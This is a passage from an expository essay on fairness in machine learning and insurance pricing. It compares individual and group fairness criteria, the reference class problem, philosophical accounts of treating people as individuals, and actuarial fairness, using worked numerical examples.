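E_G(h) − μ_G = E_G′(h) − μ_G′

where E_G(h) is the average score in group G and μ_G is its base rate. In the bank example, the base rates are 0.50 for group A and 0.20 for group B, a gap of 0.30.

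| Average score in A | Average score in B | Group-level Lipschitz condition | Base rate tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Violated | Violated |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | Satisfied | Violated |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | Satisfied | Violated |

The group version shares two weaknesses with the original. In the fourth row, the model overestimates both groups by 0.15 and passes, like the insurer that adds £500 to every price. In the last row, the model reverses the groups and still satisfies the Lipschitz version, which limits only the size of the gap. The full criterion detects the reversal because it accounts for the direction of each error.

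Eva prefers the group version because the similarity of groups can be measured by their base rates, such as the share of members who repay a loan. Individuals have no base rate, since a single person either repays or doesn't. Using base rates also avoids the regress of using one model to check another.

Someone still has to choose the groups and decide whether to trust the records. In Binns's lending example, clerks were more lenient about late repayments by men, so women's recorded base rate looks worse than it should. A model can match that base rate perfectly and still repeat the clerks' bias. Eva replies that a statistical criterion applies to a model's predictions, not to how the data arose, and that a lender could still favour a disadvantaged group when turning scores into decisions. That may be a reasonable division of labour, but someone must still make a moral judgement outside the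 criterion, much as with a similarity metric.

### Which unfair practices do group criteria catch?

Eva compares the two conditions on six practices that Dwork and colleagues wanted to prevent. Four of them disadvantage a group directly or through a stand-in such as postcode. The Lipschitz condition rules these out only if the metric counts members and non-members as similar, and the group version does so reliably only if their base rates are similar. Eva considers this a draw. But when base rates differ, the group version can allow even open discrimination. The bank that scores everyone in A at 0.50 and everyone in B at 0.20 uses only group membership, yet it satisfies base rate tracking exactly.

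The other two practices mistreat particular people. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, a firm deliberately picks the weakest members of a minority. In reverse tokenism, it turns down a well-qualified person from the majority so that it can cite that case when minority applicants complain. Eva concedes that the group version can miss both. For example, if a lender swaps the scores of a strong and a weak applicant from the same group, the group's average stays the same.

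Eva answers that the Lipschitz condition catches the swap only if someone supplies a good metric. He also says that the swap may not be unfair to the group, since one member gains what another loses. That is true, but he thereby concedes that an individual can be treated unfairly when the group is not, which is why Dwork and colleagues wanted an individual test. His most practical answer is to add other group criteria, because the group's error rates or calibration will change if the lender swaps many strong applicants with weak ones.

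There are limits to how far group criteria can be combined. Stewart and colleagues, who include Eva, prove that a model cannot satisfy both base rate tracking and equal error rates unless its predictions are perfect or the groups' base rates are the same. The theorem does not rule out combining equal error rates with the group-level Lipschitz condition alone. But a step in their proof implies that this combination adds nothing. When the error rates are equal,

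gap in average scores = gap in base rates × (1 − f⁺ − f⁻)

where f⁺ is the average score of people without the trait, and f⁻ is how far below 1 the average score is among people with it. The bank in the first example approved 10 per cent of those who would default and refused 20 per cent of those who would repay. Counting an approval as a score of 1 and a refusal as 0, the gap should be 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, and the bank did approve 45 per cent of group A and 24 per cent of group B. The multiplier is never above 1 or below −1, so any model with equal error rates already satisfies the group-level Lipschitz condition.

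Some score swaps affect none of these criteria. Suppose two people in group B would both repay, but one has a spotless record and a score of 0.90, while the other has several missed payments and a score of 0.55. If the bank exchanges their scores, the averages, error rates and calibration stay the same, because they depend only on each person's group, score and outcome. But if other applicants with spotless records still had 0.90, a metric based on payment records would show that similar applicants now had different scores.

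An honest attempt at group fairness can also treat people arbitrarily. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) examines a common way to equalise error rates, in which a lender sets two cut-offs for each group, approves everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and gives everyone in between the same fixed chance. On American credit data, a white applicant with a credit score of 25 had a 50 per cent chance of a loan, while one with 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default. An applicant with 49.5 had the same chance as the one with 25, who was 6.6 times as likely to default.

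Small and colleagues replace the jumps with curves that rise gradually between the cut-offs. In tests on the credit data and on COMPAS, the curves made the treatment of similar people more consistent while preserving group fairness and accuracy. But they count any two people from different protected groups as dissimilar, so their method does not address differences in treatment between a black and a white applicant with the same credit score.

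### How many groups would be enough?

An auditor could catch the exchange of 0.90 and 0.55 by dividing group B according to payment records, since the average score of people with spotless records would fall. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, study how far such divisions can go. They define a comparison as any set of pairs of people. For every comparison S in a chosen collection, their condition requires

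average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over S ≤ average of d(x, x′) over S + τ

where f is the model's score, d is the similarity metric and τ is a small tolerance. If the collection contains every single pair, this is the Lipschitz condition with a tolerance. If it contains only comparisons between traditional groups, such as races, the protection is very weak. When one group has better credit on average, a model can score all its members above everyone in the other group, including unqualified members above qualified people from the other group.

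Between these extremes, the number of comparisons matters less than their size. The method learns about the metric from a sample of pairs whose distances people have judged, and the sample it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For example, twenty yes-or-no features define about 3.5 billion groups if each feature can be required, excluded or ignored. By the paper's bound, checking 3.5 billion comparisons takes less than ten times as many judgements as checking ten, if the smallest comparison is equally large in both cases.

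Comparisons that cover few pairs require more judgements because a random sample rarely includes those pairs. If the smallest comparison makes up 0.01 per cent of all pairs instead of 1 per cent, the bound on the number of judgements is a hundred times higher. Among 1,000 people, a single pair is one of 499,500. Computing time is also an obstacle. Kim and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient algorithm can find accurate predictions that satisfy the condition for every possible collection of comparisons.

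Binns classifies tests on very fine subgroups as group fairness, and their guarantees support that classification. Suppose the people in a comparison are 0.01 apart on average, and τ is also 0.01. Kim and colleagues' result then implies that at least 90 per cent of the pairs satisfy the Lipschitz condition to within 0.20. The remaining pairs have no such guarantee, and an applicant can't tell from the result whether they are in one of those pairs. Under the Lipschitz condition, by contrast, two applicants can prove a violation with their own cases, a property Ben-David and colleagues call finite evidence.

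Base rate tracking can't close this gap by using ever smaller groups. In a group of one, the base rate is 1 if the person will repay and 0 if not. If some applicants will repay and others won't, a model could satisfy the criterion only by predicting every outcome perfectly. Replacing the outcome with the person's probability of repaying would avoid this, but a lender has to estimate that probability from data about other people, and must first decide which of them are similar enough to the applicant.

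## What would it mean to treat someone as an individual?

Several philosophers argue that a decision-maker can generalise about people and still treat them as individuals, provided it meets certain conditions. They reject the assumption behind the generalisation objection, that a model fails to treat people as individuals if it judges them by features they share with others.

In 1965, managers at Dewey's, a hamburger restaurant in Philadelphia, told staff to turn away troublemakers, and the staff refused to serve anyone who looked gay. Protesters handed out leaflets asking the restaurant to consider how each person behaved. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly (2018) uses this case to ask what the staff did wrong. One answer is that they judged customers by their group. By that standard, a lost child who expects help from a stranger in a shop uniform also does something wrong,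 which nobody would say. Beeghly calls this the problem of absurdity.

Schauer doubts that it is wrong to rely on statistically sound generalisations. In a passage that Beeghly quotes, he writes that the belief that this is wrong "may not even be plausible". In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson agrees that people may generalise, but thinks that the demand to be "treated as an individual" still has a point. Eidelson (2020) later separated two meanings of that phrase.

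In the thin sense, treating people as individuals means deciding case by case, using more information and narrower groups. A football manager does this by setting a different training routine for each player. A town does it by testing every dog for safety instead of banning certain breeds, though it still generalises by testing dogs but not cats. Case-by-case decisions are often more accurate, but they may not be worthwhile if mistakes do little harm.

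In the thick sense, treating someone as an individual means respecting their individuality. A patient who complains that doctors see only her weight is asking for respect, and more medical tests might not satisfy her. A decision can also leave out individual details without being disrespectful. In 1979 the US Supreme Court let New York's transit authority refuse to employ anyone receiving methadone treatment. The court thought the blanket rule was probably unwise, but found that it implied no disrespect for the people it excluded.

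In the thin sense, a model with hundreds of features treats people as individuals better than a clerk who applies three rules. Whether it can do so in the thick sense depends on what respect requires.

### Using all the available information

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes that one person treats another as an individual if and only if the treatment takes account of all relevant information reasonably available. Statistics count as information, so generalising is allowed. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, apply the definition to a college official who rejects an applicant called Muhammad because his name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate. The official has Muhammad's CV but barely looks at it, and so fails to treat him as an individual.

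A model could meet this standard. If a bank could find out why an applicant had missed payments by adding one question to its form, it should ask and let the model use the answer.

The weakness is the phrase "reasonably available". Beeghly imagines a man whom a closed sect has taught to despise gay people, and who thinks the worst of some protesters as his bus passes them. The more sheltered his life has been, the less information was available to him, and the stronger the case that he treated the protesters as individuals. A bank could exploit the same weakness by collecting very little data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related problem, which the philosopher David Grant calls evidentiary unfairness, in which poor people who would repay a loan often have few ways to show that they differ from their neighbours.

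Eidelson also objects that the definition replaces a complaint about disrespect with a general duty to be careful with evidence. A town would also break that duty by ignoring a dog's test results.

### Respecting people's choices

Eidelson's own account has two conditions. The character condition requires a decision-maker to give reasonable weight to relevant, reasonably available evidence of how someone has shaped their life through their choices. The agency condition forbids judging what someone will choose in a way that disparages their ability to choose. Beeghly illustrates the agency condition with a guest who expects a woman at a party to pick up a baby. The expectation denies that she has a choice if the guest thinks biology forces women to love babies, but not if the guest only thinks that women usually love them.

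Eidelson's account explains a common complaint about hiring. *Differences that make a difference* describes an ambitious young woman whom employers pass over because women leave work to raise children more often than men do. She has never considered leaving, and asks them not to judge her by her group. On this account, an employer may know the statistics about women but must also give weight to what she has done with her career.

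Munch and Knudsen object that autonomy and individuality are different. Wrongly locking someone up violates their autonomy, but doesn't obviously ignore their individuality. They propose instead that treating people as individuals means recognising them as agents, whose actions come from their own beliefs, desires and intentions. When people act together, it can be a mistake not to treat them as members of a group. But people do not act together merely because they share a race or sex, so judging someone by race or sex alone ignores their agency.

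A model can partly satisfy Eidelson's conditions. A predicted probability leaves open what an applicant will choose, and a bank can give the model evidence of past choices, such as whether the applicant kept paying during a period of unemployment. But the model learns how much that evidence matters from other people who made similar choices. If an applicant did something that nobody in the records had done, the model has no basis for weighting it, while a human official could at least ask about it. Eidelson's account permits generalising, which weakens Binns's argument that individual fairness is really about groups. But the Lipschitz condition still falls short of Eidelson's account, because it doesn't require the metric to include evidence of people's choices.

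### Which group gives the right probability?

Even a decision-maker who is willing to generalise has to decide which group to generalise from. Everyone belongs to many groups, and each may give a different probability. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of people whose past outcomes the decision-maker uses to estimate one person's probability. The problem goes back to the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach named it.

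In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) uses the problem to argue against a popular defence of calibration. Defenders say that if a model is calibrated within groups, a score means the same thing for every group. In Hu's example, everyone in eight equal-sized groups has a risk score of 8 out of 10.

| Race | Age | Sex | Share who have the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 35 | Male | 80% |
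| Black | 35 | Female | 80% |
| Black | 20 | Male | 100% |
| Black | 20 | Female | 60% |
| White | 35 | Male | 100% |
| White | 35 | Female | 60% |
| White | 20 | Male | 90% |
| White | 20 | Female | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race, because 80 per cent of black people and 80 per cent of white people have the outcome. It is also calibrated by age, and by race and age together. But it is not calibrated by sex, because 92.5 per cent of the men and 67.5 per cent of the women have the outcome.

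Emily is white, female and 20. Her score suggests a probability of 80 per cent if an official considers only her race or only her age, 67.5 per cent if the official considers only her sex, and 70 per cent if the official considers all three together. Calibration by race doesn't determine which figure the official should use.

Calibrating the model for more groups helps, but only a perfect model can be calibrated for every group. If a model makes any mistakes, someone can define a group of only the people it was wrong about, and the model's scores will be wrong for that group.

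Hu adds that the defence assumes knowledge that would make calibration unnecessary. To know that calibration by race determines what Emily's score means, an official would have to know that race is the right reference class for her, so that learning her sex or that she has a disability wouldn't change the estimate. The same would have to hold for everyone with whom the official compares her. But an official who could find each person's right reference class could look up the outcome rate in that class instead.

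A defender could reply that calibration concerns groups and guarantees nothing about Emily. Hu thinks this makes calibration much less valuable, and makes the same point about base rate tracking, using Eva's own example of a model that scores drivers by their credit records.

| Drivers | Model's risk score | Actual accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 5% | 3.75% |
| Young, bad credit | 10% | 3.75% |
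| Old, good credit | 5% | 2.5% |
| Old, bad credit | 10% | 5% |

Young and old drivers have the same average score and the same average accident rate, so Eva considers the model fair to both. But an old driver with good credit gets the same score as a young one who is 1.5 times as likely to crash. The model correspondingly underestimates the risk of old drivers with bad credit, but that does not help those with good credit. It also gives young drivers different scores depending on their credit record, although the record makes no difference to their accident rate.

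Hu accepts that a regulator can still use calibration to find groups that a model scores badly. But the regulator can't treat passing a calibration test as proof that each person's score is right.

Philosophers have proposed rules for choosing a reference class. Rudolf Carnap recommended using one's total evidence, which resembles Lippert-Rasmussen's definition. But the more facts an official includes about Emily, the fewer people share them all, until there are no statistics left to use. Another rule is to choose the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but someone must then decide how much data is enough. Alan Hájek has argued that every major interpretation of probability faces the reference class problem, and he is pessimistic about such rules.

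### One person has only one outcome

Officials can't choose between the classes by checking Emily's own probability directly, because she either has the outcome or doesn't, and both results are possible under any probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose one model gives a borrower a 70 per cent chance of default and another gives 90 per cent. Default is about 1.3 times as likely under the second model as under the first, while repayment is three times as likely under the first as under the second. Neither outcome would prove either model wrong. The same two estimates for a coin landing heads would be easy to tell apart, because 1,000 tosses would produce about 700 heads in one case and 900 in the other.

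*People are not coins* (Hertweck et al., 2023) uses this difference to answer the philosopher Brian Hedden's argument about group fairness. Hedden imagines a model that predicts whether each person's coin will land heads, using the coin's known bias. Its predictions are perfectly fair but violate most group fairness criteria, so Hedden concludes that fairness doesn't require those criteria. Hertweck and her co-authors reply that the example depends on having information about each coin. Models that make predictions about people have to use other people's data, because nobody can rerun a person's life a thousand times. Hedden's argument therefore doesn't show that the criteria are unnecessary for such models. They also think that the duty to treat people as individuals can give way to other duties, such as preventing a greater harm.

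An auditor can still check a model's calibration across many people, but different models can pass that test while disagreeing about particular people.

We can show this with Hu's table. Suppose one model uses only race and sex, and another uses only age and sex. Each assigns a person the average outcome rate among people who share those features. The two models assign the same rate to four of the eight groups and different rates to the other four.

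| Group | Score from race and sex | Score from age and sex | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men aged 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Black women aged 20 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| White men aged 35 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| White women aged 35 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Both models are calibrated across the whole population and equally accurate, with an average squared difference between score and outcome of 0.144. If a court treats anyone who scores above 0.68 as high risk, both models are right about 72.5 per cent of people. But one model labels a 20-year-old black woman high risk and a 35-year-old white woman low risk, while the other does the reverse. The court cannot choose between the models on accuracy, so each woman's label depends on which one it happened to buy.

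### Is a narrower group better for the person?

One could reply that a finer generalisation is still better than a cruder one. In the example, a model that used race, age and sex together would give both women a score of 0.60, lower than either of the other models gave them. It would also be more accurate overall, since the average squared error falls from 0.160 when everyone gets 0.80 to 0.144 with two features and 0.138 with all three.

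This is a good reason to prefer finer models, but they improve accuracy on average, and some people are worse off. Emily's score falls from 0.80 to 0.70, while a 20-year-old black man's rises from 0.80 to 1. He may have no complaint about accuracy, since everyone in his group had the outcome. But the model now predicts the outcome for him with certainty because of three features he didn't choose.

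Narrower groups also contain less data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bank whose records include several borrowers called Jamila, all of whom defaulted. A model could learn that the name predicts default and reject a new applicant called Jamila who would have repaid. With 80 people in a group and a true rate of 80 per cent, the typical error in the estimated rate is about 4 percentage points. With ten people and a true rate of 70 per cent, it is about 14 points. Beyond some point, dividing a group further makes the estimates worse.

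The reply succeeds if treating someone as an individual only means being more precise. It is weaker if respect is what matters, because extra precision can come from a person's postcode or browsing history as easily as from their choices. Collecting this data may also invade their privacy.

### Asking an auditor what someone is due

Some researchers have tried to avoid comparisons by testing each decision against what the person is due. Telukunta and Nadendla (2021), in *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions*, propose that a system g is fair if, for every person x,

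d(g(x), f(x)) < ε

Here f(x) is the decision that an expert auditor thinks x should get, d measures the difference between the two decisions, and ε is a tolerance. Suppose an auditor thinks Tom should pay his expected claims of £400, and the tolerance is £20. A price of £900 fails this test even if Maya also pays £900, although equal prices would satisfy the Lipschitz condition for the two of them.

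Telukunta and Nadendla also prove that a system whose decisions are close to those of a consistent auditor must be fairly consistent too. If the auditor's prices for similar drivers differ by at most £10, and the insurer's prices are within £20 of the auditor's, then the insurer's prices for similar drivers differ by at most £50 (£20 + £10 + £20).

This approach depends on the auditor being right. Telukunta and Nadendla acknowledge that auditors can be biased, and suggest comparing them with a benchmark whose biases are known, such as a trained expert. But they measure bias with comparative tests, including individual fairness and statistical parity. An expert who set every driver's price £500 too high could pass the individual fairness test, and so could an auditor who agreed with that expert.

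Their experiments don't show that real auditors can do the job, because the researchers wrote the auditors' rules themselves. One rule for the COMPAS data, as printed, predicts that someone with ten earlier offences will reoffend if the current charge is a misdemeanour, but not if it is a felony. The researchers still accepted the rule as a fair benchmark because its results differed little between groups.

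Whether the auditor needs other people's data depends on what the auditor is judging. If an airline owes a refund to everyone whose flight it cancelled, an auditor can check one passenger's claim without knowing anything about the others, so a model that applied this rule would meet a truly individual standard. But what Tom is due depends on his expected claims, which the auditor can estimate only from experience of other drivers. The test therefore still relies on generalisation, even though it no longer compares customers' prices.

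### Estimating the decision that people deserved

Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, replace the auditor with a statistical estimate of the "desert decision", the decision someone deserves given their actions, efforts or abilities. Nobody can observe this decision, so they treat the recorded decision as a distorted version of it and try to remove the distortion.

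In hiring, for example, the method makes three main assumptions:

- Among applicants with the same relevant qualifications, race makes no difference to who deserves an interview.
- Employers sometimes reject deserving black applicants and accept undeserving white ones, but never the reverse.
- Some recorded feature, such as the quality of a résumé, affects who deserves an interview but not how often employers make these unfair decisions.

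Suppose employers call back the following shares of otherwise similar applicants.

| Name on the résumé | Lower-quality résumé | Higher-quality résumé |
|---|---|---|
| White-sounding | 28% | 55% |
| Black-sounding | 12% | 30% |

Under the assumptions, discrimination lowers the callback rates for black applicants with higher- and lower-quality résumés by the same proportion, so the ratio between the two rates stays the same. Applicants with higher-quality résumés must therefore deserve a callback 2.5 times as often (30 ÷ 12). Favouritism likewise lowers both rejection rates for white applicants by the same proportion, so the share who don't deserve a callback must be 0.625 times as large among those with higher-quality résumés (45 ÷ 72). Both ratios hold only if 20 per cent of applicants with lower-quality résumés and 50 per cent of those with higher-quality ones deserve a callback. Employers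 therefore rejected 40 per cent of the deserving black applicants and called back 10 per cent of the undeserving white ones.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to an experiment that sent employers 4,870 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. Employers called back 9.7 per cent of those with white-sounding names and 6.5 per cent of those with black-sounding names. The method estimated that 1.6 per cent of all decisions differed from the one the applicant deserved, mostly because of discrimination against black applicants. The discrimination was concentrated in applications for sales jobs.

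They also compared their rule with an ordinary model trained to predict the actual callbacks, setting both to call back about the same number of applicants. The ordinary model rejected 39 per cent of the résumés that their rule selected, and 65 per cent of those with black-sounding names. This shows how much an applicant's result can depend on what the designers decided to predict, although it is not a test of equally accurate models, because the two have different targets.

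The accuracy of the estimates depends on assumptions that the data can sometimes disprove but never confirm. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues let employers favour the disadvantaged group, and discriminate against the advantaged one, 10 per cent of the time. Ranges that should have contained the true amount of unfairness 95 per cent of the time then did so only about 84 per cent.

The method also bases its estimate of what applicants deserve largely on employers' decisions. It removes the effect of race, but if employers wrongly reject applicants of every race who have gaps in their careers, it treats those rejections as deserved. Its final score is the estimated share of people with the same recorded features who deserve a callback, so an applicant whose merits don't appear in those features gets the same score as everyone else who has them.

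## Does a personalised premium reflect a person's own risk?

Actuarial fairness requires a driver's pure premium to equal their expected claims. This standard seems to give insurers an easier task than employers who want to know what applicants deserve, but an insurer still has to estimate expected claims from the records of similar drivers. The estimate depends on which features the insurer uses to decide who is similar.

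### Four prices for one driver

In its simplest form, the estimate is an average. If X stands for the features that an insurer records and Y for a customer's claims in a year, the pure premium for someone with features x is

E[Y | X = x]

which means the average claims of people with those features. With many features, the insurer uses a model to approximate this average.

Suppose every accident costs £10,000, and district B has 400 drivers, with 100 in each row of this table.

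| Drivers | Accident rate | Price by district | Price by district and mileage | Price by district and age | Price by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, low mileage | 6% | £700 | £400 | £900 | £600 |
| Older, low mileage | 2% | £700 | £400 | £500 | £200 |
| Young, high mileage | 12% | £700 | £1,000 | £900 | £1,200 |
| Older, high mileage | 8% | £700 | £1,000 | £500 | £800 |

An insurer that prices only by district expects 28 accidents costing £280,000 in total, so it charges each of the 400 drivers £700. If it also uses mileage, it expects eight accidents among the 200 low-mileage drivers and charges each of them £400. If it uses age instead of mileage, it groups a young low-mileage driver with young people who drive a lot and charges that driver £900. If it uses district, mileage and age, it charges the same driver £600.

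In every column, the premiums from each class exactly cover that class's expected claims. The insurer could therefore present any of the four prices as the young low-mileage driver's expected claims and support it with accurate records. Adding a feature doesn't always bring the price closer to £600. The district price is £100 away, but adding mileage makes the gap £200 and adding age makes it £300.

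Even £600 is only the average for a narrower class. Suppose half the young low-mileage drivers use their phones at the wheel and have an accident rate of 10 per cent, while the other half have a rate of 2 per cent. An insurer that could detect phone use would charge the first group £1,000 and the second £200, instead of charging both £600.

### From shared pools to "groups of one"

The idea that customers should pay for their own risk is fairly recent. *Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2023) begins its history with nineteenth-century courts, which treated an accident as somebody's fault and tried to establish whose. Between about 1870 and 1910, workplace accidents rose sharply in industrial countries. Nobody could predict which workers would be hurt, but the totals were regular enough to plan for, and people came to think it fair for everyone to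 contribute equally to a common fund.

François Ewald, a French scholar of the welfare state, concluded from this history that "strictly speaking there is no such thing as an individual risk". He argued that risk becomes calculable only when an insurer spreads it over a population, and that insurance without a population would be just a bet.

Private insurers divided their customers into classes. In 1909, the Kansas insurance regulator called a rate "not unfairly discriminatory" if it treated similar people in the same way, according to *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (Barry and Charpentier, 2022). Dwork and colleagues proposed much the same principle for algorithms a century later. Heras, Pradier and Teira trace the idea of equal prices for equal risks to an Aristotelian principle of justice in exchange, which writers formalised in the sixteenth century. The economist Kenneth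 Arrow gave actuarial fairness its modern formulation in 1963.

Insurers also used class averages to defend racial discrimination. In 1884 Massachusetts banned life insurers from charging black customers different rates from white ones. Frederick Hoffman, supported by the insurer Prudential, responded in 1896 with a book on the higher mortality of black Americans, and argued that equal rates would be statistically unfair. He attributed the difference in mortality to race itself, whereas others would have looked for causes in living conditions.

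Laurence Barry's *Insurance, Big Data and Changing Conceptions of Fairness* (2020) examines the proceedings of an American actuarial society over the twentieth century. Actuaries at first assumed they could measure risk only for a whole group, but gradually came to see fairness as matching each premium to an "individual risk".

Critics of insurers contributed to this change. From the late 1970s, American feminists campaigned against pricing by sex and asked for prices that followed individual risk more closely. They argued, for example, that women's car insurance claims cost less because women drove less, so insurers should price by mileage instead. Mileage is more clearly connected to accidents than sex is, but an insurer that prices by mileage still charges each driver the average for their mileage class.

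The logical end of this process is a "group of one", in which each customer pays only for their own risk. Insurers hope to get closer to it with telematics devices, which record how, when and how far someone drives. In *From pool to profile*, Cevolini and Esposito describe policies that convert speed, braking, cornering and night driving into a monthly score. A good score earns a reward, such as a discount on renewal. Insurers still use traditional features, such as age and engine power, alongside these data.

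Older ideas about insurance persist. Fröhlich and Williamson note that public healthcare systems still tend to follow the logic of solidarity, and *That's Not Fair* (2025) describes the choice between solidarity and actuarial fairness in insurance as a puzzle. In 2022 Barry and Charpentier wrote that insurers had not yet changed their pricing models much, apart from pilot projects.

### Is there an individual risk to measure?

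Frezal (2017), in *Re-Think the Risk*, argues that an insurer and its customer face different situations when they sign the same contract. An insurer with 10,000 customers may know that about 1,000 of them will develop cancer. Each customer knows only that they may be among those 1,000. The insurer can tell a customer that their probability is 10 per cent, but perhaps a tenth of the customers were certain to develop cancer and the rest certain not to.

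The 10 per cent figure therefore depends on the reference class the insurer chooses. Frezal concludes that someone must first decide which differences between customers to ignore, and that this is a matter of judgement.

Frezal and Barry later applied this distinction to fairness. In Fröhlich and Williamson's summary, they argue that expected claims are the right figure for an insurer considering its customers together, but not necessarily a fair price for one customer. They accuse supporters of actuarial fairness of confusing a group's average cost with what each member ought to pay. In district B, the insurer needs £600 from each of the 100 young low-mileage drivers to pay for six accidents, but none of those drivers will cost it £600. If the forecast is right, six will cost £10,000 each and the other 94 will cost nothing.

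A defender could reply that sellers often base fair prices on averages. A buffet restaurant sets its price by what diners eat on average, and few people would call that a confusion. This is a reasonable defence of the £600 price, but the restaurant doesn't tell diners that they are paying for what they each ate, so a defender who relies on the comparison has to give up the claim that the price is personal.

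Frezal goes further and says that an expected value means nothing to someone who faces an event only once, which seems too strong. A driver deciding whether to buy insurance has good reason to treat a 6 per cent chance of an accident differently from a 60 per cent chance, even though they will live through the coming year only once.

Fröhlich and Williamson connect actuarial fairness to calibration. They call prices calibrated for a set of groups if, in every group G,

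E[Ŷ(X) − Y | X ∈ G] = 0

where Ŷ(X) is the price for someone with features X. In other words, each group's premiums equal its claims on average. They prove that if an insurer divides its customers into separate groups and charges everyone their group's average, the prices are calibrated for those groups. Any other calibrated prices must vary within at least one group.

Each column of the table is calibrated in this sense for its own classes. If the whole district is one group, everyone pays £700, which is full solidarity. As the groups get smaller, the insurer approaches a separate price for each combination of features. Calibration therefore can't settle the dispute between solidarity and personalised pricing, because both are calibrated, but for different sets of groups. Fröhlich and Williamson suggest thinking of a reference class as a class of solidarity. By choosing a column, the insurer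 decides which drivers will share the cost of one another's accidents.

Fröhlich and Williamson also argue that personalised pricing still groups customers but hides the groups. A neural network bases its predictions on customers who are similar in ways that may be impossible to explain. Women could see that insurers priced by sex and organise against it, but customers whom a network treats alike don't know who the others are. Fröhlich and Williamson quote the legal scholar Kenneth Abraham, who wrote that "No one has a true expected loss", and agree with Binns that such predictions are not truly individual.

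Baumann and Loi (2023), in *Fairness and Risk*, think by contrast that every customer has a well-defined expected value of claims, even though nobody can measure it. If they are right, £600 could be the wrong price for a particular young driver, although the driver could never prove it, whereas on Abraham's view there is no correct individual figure to compare the price with. The insurer's records would be the same in either case, so they cannot be used to settle the question.

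Heras, Pradier and Teira (2024), in *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness*, avoid the question by basing fairness on agreement. They consider a price fair if the insurer and the customer agree on it while equally uncertain about the insured event and sharing all relevant information about it. They treat risk estimates as regulated conventions that partly track the real world. Different mortality models, for example, give life expectancies for Japanese women in 2070 that are 11 years apart. Regulators limit how far insurers' estimates can differ and decide which features insurers may use, so that customers can compare prices without being experts.

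By this standard, all four prices in district B could be fair. But telematics makes equal uncertainty harder to achieve, because an insurer may learn something about a driver's habits that the driver doesn't know. Heras and colleagues rely on regulation to correct such imbalances. Their account also seems to require the insurer to share what it has learned, at least if it affects the driver's chance of an accident.

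### The case for finer prices

Even if no price is truly individual, an insurer may have good reasons to use narrower classes, such as competition. Suppose two insurers in district B charge everyone £700, and one starts offering low-mileage drivers £400. The other insurer's low-mileage drivers all switch, leaving it with only high-mileage drivers, whose claims average £1,000. It loses £300 on each until it raises its price. This is a form of adverse selection, in which a price attracts or keeps mainly the customers who cost more than they pay.

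A third insurer could then offer older low-mileage drivers a £200 premium. Once those drivers leave, the young low-mileage drivers who remain cost £600 each on average, so their premium has to rise from £400 to £600. Their driving hasn't changed, but the older drivers no longer share their costs. Baumann and Loi add that an insurer can't avoid this problem by charging everyone the same, unless the law forces low-risk people to buy insurance at that price.

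More personalised premiums also reduce subsidies between customers. If every driver pays £700, an older low-mileage driver pays £500 more than their expected claims and a young high-mileage driver pays £500 less. The case for that subsidy is weak for someone who drives a lot for pleasure and stronger for a nurse who drives between patients' homes, but the insurer's table doesn't distinguish between them.

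Prices can also encourage people to avoid accidents. A driver can respond to a price based on mileage by driving less, but not to one based on age, which they can't change. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) calculates which changes in behaviour would lower a driver's predicted claims. In its example, the model predicts 0.22 claims a year for a driver who mostly travels in the evening rush hour and has had at least one episode of extreme acceleration and braking. Two of the recommended sets of changes would lower the prediction to 0.10 and 0.07.

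A driver whose predicted risk falls won't necessarily have fewer accidents, because a feature can help predict claims without causing them. In *Cost-sensitive Multi-class AdaBoost for Understanding Driving Behavior with Telematics* (2020), the five most useful telematics features included the share of trips on Tuesdays and the share on Thursdays. A driver who moved a weekly trip from Tuesday to Wednesday might get a different price, but would hardly be any safer.

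### Does personalisation end risk pooling?

Cevolini and Esposito warn that individual predictions could undermine insurance, which works because customers share their uncertainty about who will have an accident. If drivers with a low predicted risk refuse to share costs with others, those who most need cover may be unable to afford it. The reinsurer Swiss Re, in *Fair risk assessment in the era of big data*, calls it a misperception that big data will end risk pooling, because customers whose losses are lower than expected will still help pay for those whose losses are higher.

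A formula that Barry and Charpentier use helps to separate the two claims:

Var[Y] = E[Var(Y | Θ)] + Var(E[Y | Θ])

Var is the variance, which measures how widely claims vary, and Θ stands for everything that would perfectly describe a customer's risk. The first term on the right is the variation due to chance, which the insurer bears. The second is the variation in expected claims, which the insurer passes on to customers when it charges them according to risk.

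If age and mileage were all that mattered in district B, prices by all three features would range from £200 to £1,200, but the second term would be only 2 per cent of the total variance. The other 98 per cent would be chance, which the insurer would still pool. Swiss Re is therefore right that detailed pricing leaves plenty to insure. But this doesn't answer the concern about affordability, since young high-mileage drivers would still pay £500 more than under a single district price.

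In practice, nobody knows Θ. Barry and Charpentier describe how actuaries came to see finer classes as a way of getting closer to it, and any remaining mismatch as a bias that makes some customers subsidise others. On that view, the district's £700 price is a mistake, but on the older view of solidarity it is a decision to share costs more widely.

### How much does driving data add?

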